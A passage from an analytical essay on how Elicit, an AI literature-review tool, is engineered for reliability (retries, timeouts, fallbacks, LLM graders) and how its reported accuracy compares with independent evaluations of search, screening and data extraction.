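The case for very small steps was stronger in 2022, partly because models could not process much text at once. The version of GPT-3 that Reppert and colleagues used was limited to 4,096 tokens (fragments of words), or roughly 14,000 characters, for the prompt and answer combined. Many papers are longer. The team wrote that their recipes mostly worked by helping the model use long documents. They also thought process supervision was ahead only because models were weak. Without better tools, they expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush" it on performance.

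By 2026, leading models could read a whole trial report in one call, so there was much less reason to ask about each paragraph separately. Stronger models also make longer chains practical, because halving the error rate per step allows about twice as many steps at the same overall reliability. Reppert and colleagues had expected models eventually to write the decompositions themselves, and Elicit's research agent now does something close to this. Its tasks can be far larger than Brady's question about a single paragraph. People still need good traces to oversee such systems. *Agent Trajectory Explorer*, by Desmond, Lee and colleagues at IBM Research, describes a viewer for agents' work, motivated by how hard the raw records are for people to follow.

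A model given a larger context may not use everything in it, and readers can't tell which passage led to its answer, even if it quotes one. Reppert and colleagues pointed out that splitting the work solves part of this problem. If one call writes down the evidence and a second call receives only that evidence, the evidence must have played a part in the answer.

For the magnesium trial, a sensible split today might therefore have only a few steps. One call processes the whole report and extracts every passage about who knew the group assignments. Ordinary code checks that the quotations appear in the report. A second call takes only the quotations and classifies the trial as double-blind or not. This would still fail if the first call missed the passage about the nurses, so the best extra step is probably a separate search for anyone who saw the allocation list.

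## Making a dependable product from unreliable models

Each small task in a decomposition needs a model call, usually to another company's servers, and the call may get no response. In their 2024 article, Brady and Wiggins described such calls as prone to errors even in normal operation and slow, sometimes taking tens of seconds where ordinary software takes milliseconds. The same prompt can also produce very different answers on two tries. An answer might have a small formatting error that stops the program from reading it, or it might be correctly formatted but have the wrong meaning.

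In the conventional software Brady was used to, most of the unpredictability came from users. A language model adds unpredictability at the core of the program, so engineers have to think defensively "downwards as well as upwards". Brady calls this a fault-first mindset, which means designing for the ways software will fail before designing for the case where everything works. He thought people who run very large systems had always needed these methods, but that a product built on language models needs them from its first day, even with few users.

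### Timeouts, retries and parallel calls

Brady looked up Elicit's statistics before recording the podcast. He said the 90th-percentile latency of its model calls, which is the time within which 90% of them finish, normally varied tenfold within half an hour or an hour. For example, it could rise from 4 seconds at noon to 40 seconds at half past twelve without anyone changing the program.

This makes it hard to choose a timeout, the point at which a program stops waiting for a call. A 10-second limit would cut off fewer than 10% of calls at noon. Half an hour later it would cut off more than 10%, perhaps most calls, and many of those would have succeeded. A 60-second limit would let most of the slow calls finish, but users would wait a minute for any call that was never going to finish.

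Elicit relied heavily on running calls in parallel. If a table needs 40 answers that take an average of 4 seconds each, requesting them one at a time takes about 160 seconds, while requesting them all at once takes only as long as the slowest call. But the slowest of 40 calls is usually very slow. If the calls are independent, the chance that all 40 finish within the 90th-percentile time is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so it helps to show each answer as it arrives.

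Suppose each of the 40 calls fails 5% of the time. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, so a program that only works when every call succeeds would break on most tables. If the program retries each failed call once, it loses an answer only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The chance of losing at least one answer falls to about 9.5%, and retrying adds two calls per table on average.

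Failures during an outage are not independent. Suppose instead that the provider is down 5% of the time and otherwise works perfectly. The average failure rate is the same, but 95% of tables come out complete and the other 5% lose all 40 answers. Retrying one of those tables immediately sends 40 more calls, which recover nothing and add load to servers that are already failing. Wiggins said that Elicit's engineers worried about the cost of retries even in ordinary use, because model calls are expensive.

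### Types and checked exceptions

A retry only helps if the program detects the error. Elicit's engineers defined the structure of their data once, in the server's Python code, and used a tool to generate matching TypeScript definitions for the browser code. If a developer then changes a field on the server, the team can catch the mismatch while building the software, before it affects users. Brady said they would probably have done this anyway, but it was especially useful when they had to fit a model's loose output into a fixed structure.

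Brady's team also used checked exceptions. A program raises an exception when an operation fails, and if the exception is checked, the calling code must explicitly handle it or pass it on. Brady admitted that few programmers like checked exceptions. They make routine code longer, but his team found that they forced engineers to think about failures they might have forgotten.

Like the fixed citation format Brady had once wanted, these tools check the form of an answer but not whether it is true, so a wrong answer of the right type raises no exception.

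### When a fallback is worse than an error

Elicit had a fallback for search, a second method it used when its main search provider failed. On the podcast, Brady and Wiggins said that when the provider became slow and unreliable, the fallback kept the page working but returned worse results, and new users had no way of knowing that Elicit was usually better. Brady said that in retrospect the team probably should not have had the fallback, which they had just replaced with an error message.

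The Elicit team kept fallbacks between language models for some crucial functions. If one company's model was down, Elicit could call another company's and stay within a few percentage points of its usual performance. This took work, because each model needed its own prompt, and code that seldom runs tends to go stale. Wiggins thought staleness was less of a problem at Elicit than elsewhere, because the product had several dozen main paths and the team changed models and prompts so often that a backup had little time to become outdated.

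Brady described a range from always responding to responding only with the best answer, and said the right point on it depended on the feature. I think showing an error instead of incomplete search results was clearly right for a research tool. A researcher can try again after an error, but may write a review from a plausible list that is missing the best papers. The model fallback is easier to defend because the team could measure how much worse the second model was.

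Brady also rejected routing all model calls through one internal gateway, a common way of making them more uniform. He thought a gateway could suit a large company that must, for instance, keep its data inside the European Union. At Elicit, it would have made it harder to try new models and combine them differently.

### Testing engineers for a fault-first mindset

Most coding interviews focus on the case where everything works. Brady said candidates often add that they would handle edge cases "in reality", but that promise was not good enough for his team. In Elicit's 60-minute coding exercise, candidates changed a small web app while interviewers acted as product manager. They might have to cancel work in progress when a user closed the tab, or keep track of which model tasks were waiting, running or finished. In a separate design exercise, interviewers asked what would happen if a machine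 died, the network slowed down or the database ran out of room.

Neither exercise was specifically about language models, and Elicit had no machine learning interview for these engineers. Still, Brady wrote that his heart sank when candidates said they were excited to learn about the subject but had not started, since so much free material was available. He saw some tension between the two things he wanted. A veteran of very large systems may be slow to give a model control, while a curious beginner may never have had to keep a busy service running. He was happy to hire either kind of person if they could learn what they lacked. He gave no evidence on whether people who did well in these interviews went on to write more reliable code.

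### Brady's prediction about prompts

Brady guessed that careful prompt wording would soon matter less, which he called a "hot take" about roughly the next five years. He did not expect it to remain a "durable differential skill", but he thought coping with slow and unreliable model calls would stay difficult for longer.

The way people use Elicit offers a rough check. In July 2024, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues revised their prompts in four rounds before testing Elicit and ChatGPT (*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, 2025). The prompts began by telling the model to act as a reviewer and follow strict rules. Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues used the titles of published reviews as search queries, and the search still found most of the right studies (*Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, 2026). The comparison is loose because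 searching and data extraction are different tasks. Elicit's research agent also now writes the instructions for other agents, so people write less of the wording themselves.

So far this supports Brady. Someone still has to decide which patients, treatments and outcomes count, and clever phrasing can't make up for a badly chosen criterion. But his five-year period runs until 2029, and two years of one company's product is weak evidence about software in general.

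### Checking the answers

Reliable calls can still return wrong answers, so users need a way to check them. In May 2026, Elicit said that every value it extracts is one click from the quotation, table or figure it came from. It also gives a reason and supporting quotations when it excludes a paper. These sources and explanations make statements much quicker to check, but they can't reveal papers the search missed.

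In 2022, Brady described a safeguard against one-sided evidence, in which Elicit shows papers with different conclusions. The same gap limits this safeguard, because Elicit can only show those papers if its search finds them. Ten accurate quotations would still mislead a reader if the search had missed ten papers that disagreed.

Elicit's staff can't check every answer by hand either, so they use language models as graders. Brady's colleagues described this approach in July 2024 in Elicit's post *Trust at scale*, and he gave feedback on it. They had tried contractors, who were cheaper than experts but usually lacked specialist knowledge. Public test sets were quick to run but did not match the tasks Elicit performs. In the simplest version of the approach, a grader receives a paper, a question and Elicit's answer, and labels the answer accurate or inaccurate.

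The grader is also an unreliable model, so people score a sample of the same answers and calculate how often the grader agrees with their scores. If agreement is low, the team changes the grader's prompt or model and tries again. Elicit said this takes less than a day, after which the grader can run on its own.

A high agreement rate can still be misleading. If 95 of 100 sample answers are correct, a grader that approves everything agrees with a careful person 95% of the time and catches no errors. The sample therefore needs plenty of wrong answers. Elicit's staff recommended drawing test cases from situations where the product had worked badly, which should help. They did not publish their agreement rates.

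For data extraction, they added gold-standard answers. This makes grading easier, because the grader only has to decide whether Elicit's answer means the same thing as the gold standard. In one example, the gold standard described a herbal extract providing 21 mg of the active compounds daily for eight weeks. Elicit's answer added the brand name and gave the dose as two 10.5 mg tablets. A good grader should accept this answer, although an exact text comparison would mark it wrong.

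By 2024 the team had hundreds of these verified answers, and it used them whenever it changed a model or extraction method. The answers took a long time to write, and detailed results kept exposing mistakes in them. They also don't suit tasks such as summaries, where many answers are acceptable. Models may favour text they wrote, so the team sometimes had one company's model grade another's. Because any change to a grader meant repeating the human check, Elicit was still using older versions of GPT-4 to grade extraction.

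### The 2026 results

On 6 May 2026, Elicit announced results from 994 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence. Tang and colleagues presented what appears to be the same evaluation at a conference in November. Their abstract does not name the tool, but its figures match Elicit's, and one author, Pradyumna Prasad, also wrote Elicit's announcement. Four of the authors work at the drug company Pfizer and four at Elicit.

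They treated the published reviews as the correct answers and tested each stage separately. In the table, recall and sensitivity both mean the share of relevant studies that the tool found or kept, and specificity means the share of irrelevant studies that it rejected.

| Stage | Reviews | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 888 | 7,532 included studies | 95.0% recall |
| Screening abstracts | 108 | 931 relevant and 5,162 irrelevant papers | 96.9% sensitivity, 92.5% specificity |
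| Screening full papers | 74 | 377 papers | 99.5% sensitivity, 70.1% specificity |
| Extracting data | 28 | 319 tasks | 95.6% accuracy |

These are good results, but no single stage used all 994 reviews, and the extraction figure comes from only 28. If the stages are independent, the search and both rounds of screening would together lose about 8% of relevant studies. The search test also left out studies without a working digital identifier, which may be harder to find. The abstract does not give the number of papers each search returned, which matters because a search can find more of the relevant studies by returning more papers.

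Relevant papers were also unusually common in the abstract-screening test, at about 15%. In one Cochrane review of breast reconstruction, only 41 of 6,308 papers were relevant. At the rates Tang and colleagues reported, screening would keep about 40 of them, along with some 470 irrelevant ones. Reviewers would still have about 5,800 fewer abstracts to read, but only about 8% of the papers kept would be relevant, compared with 70% in the test.

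### Why independent tests found lower accuracy

Lau and Golder's *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (2025) tested Elicit on four reviews in February and March 2025, including the breast reconstruction review. Another Cochrane review was about drugs in fertility treatment, and the other two were on public health. Elicit screened the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant, using criteria that the researchers had matched to the original reviews. On average, it ended up with 39.5% of the relevant studies, while the original searches had found 94.5%. It did find 11 eligible studies that the original teams had missed.

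Both search and screening contributed to the shortfall. If we add up Lau and Golder's counts, Elicit's search found 104 of the 195 publications in the original reviews, and its screening kept 70 of those. Most of the publications the search missed were in the database it used, so the main problem was probably how it ranked papers.

Elicit has since added keyword searches, in October 2025, and by May 2026 a review could gather up to 40,000 papers instead of 500. These changes probably explain much of the difference in search results, though differences between the tests may also have contributed. Lau and Golder wrote full research questions and chose recent reviews that the model was unlikely to have seen in training. Running their four questions again on the current version would be an easy way to check whether the product changes explain the difference.

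Later improvements can't explain the screening gap as easily, because Elicit reported in March 2025 that its screening correctly kept 94% of papers. It came fairly close to that in Lau and Golder's fertility review, keeping 32 of 36, but kept only 52% to 60% in the other three reviews. Questions about a drug tend to have clear criteria, while it is harder to judge from an abstract whether a local council could fund a programme. Elicit often excluded papers because a detail was uncertain.

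An engineer who plans for faults would try to catch some of these mistakes. Elicit accepted nine papers published before 2015 even though the criteria ruled them out, an error that ordinary code could catch by comparing each publication year with the cut-off. It also scored two copies of the same study differently, then included one and excluded the other.

Independent tests of data extraction gave better results. Helms Andersen and colleagues compared Elicit's answers on 30 articles with data that two people had extracted independently. Precision and recall were both 92% when answers that missed only one data point counted as correct. Elicit did best on standard items such as study design and scored 77% on the main outcome of each review. Four of its 90 answers contained made-up or wrong data. ChatGPT did about as well with the same prompts, so the test is no evidence that a specialised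 product was more accurate.

In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025) reported results from August and September 2024. Across 20 trials, they judged 4.3% of Elicit's answers different from the human ones or wrong, and 45.7% only partly equal because they left out something important. In 29.3% of cases, Elicit gave correct information that the human reviewers had omitted. The overall result looks much worse than the other study's mainly because incomplete answers were treated more strictly; the rates of wrong answers were similar.

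Elicit struggled most with results. Bianchi and colleagues rated 19 of its 20 answers about the effects of treatment as incomplete. The 95.6% accuracy in the 2026 evaluation covers methods, participants and interventions, so it is little help in judging whether Elicit has since improved on the numbers that reviewers most need. More encouragingly, Elicit cites a randomised trial in which its rate of made-up data was 1.0% across 5,100 data points, about the same as experienced human reviewers, though its answers could still have left data out.

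In 2026 Cochrane began its own study of AI tools with review teams, starting with Laser AI and Nested Knowledge rather than Elicit. Helms Andersen and colleagues proposed using Elicit cautiously, with one person extracting the data, Elicit extracting it separately, and a second person settling the differences. In their test, Elicit and ChatGPT made the same mistake only once, so comparing two independent extractions would probably catch most errors.
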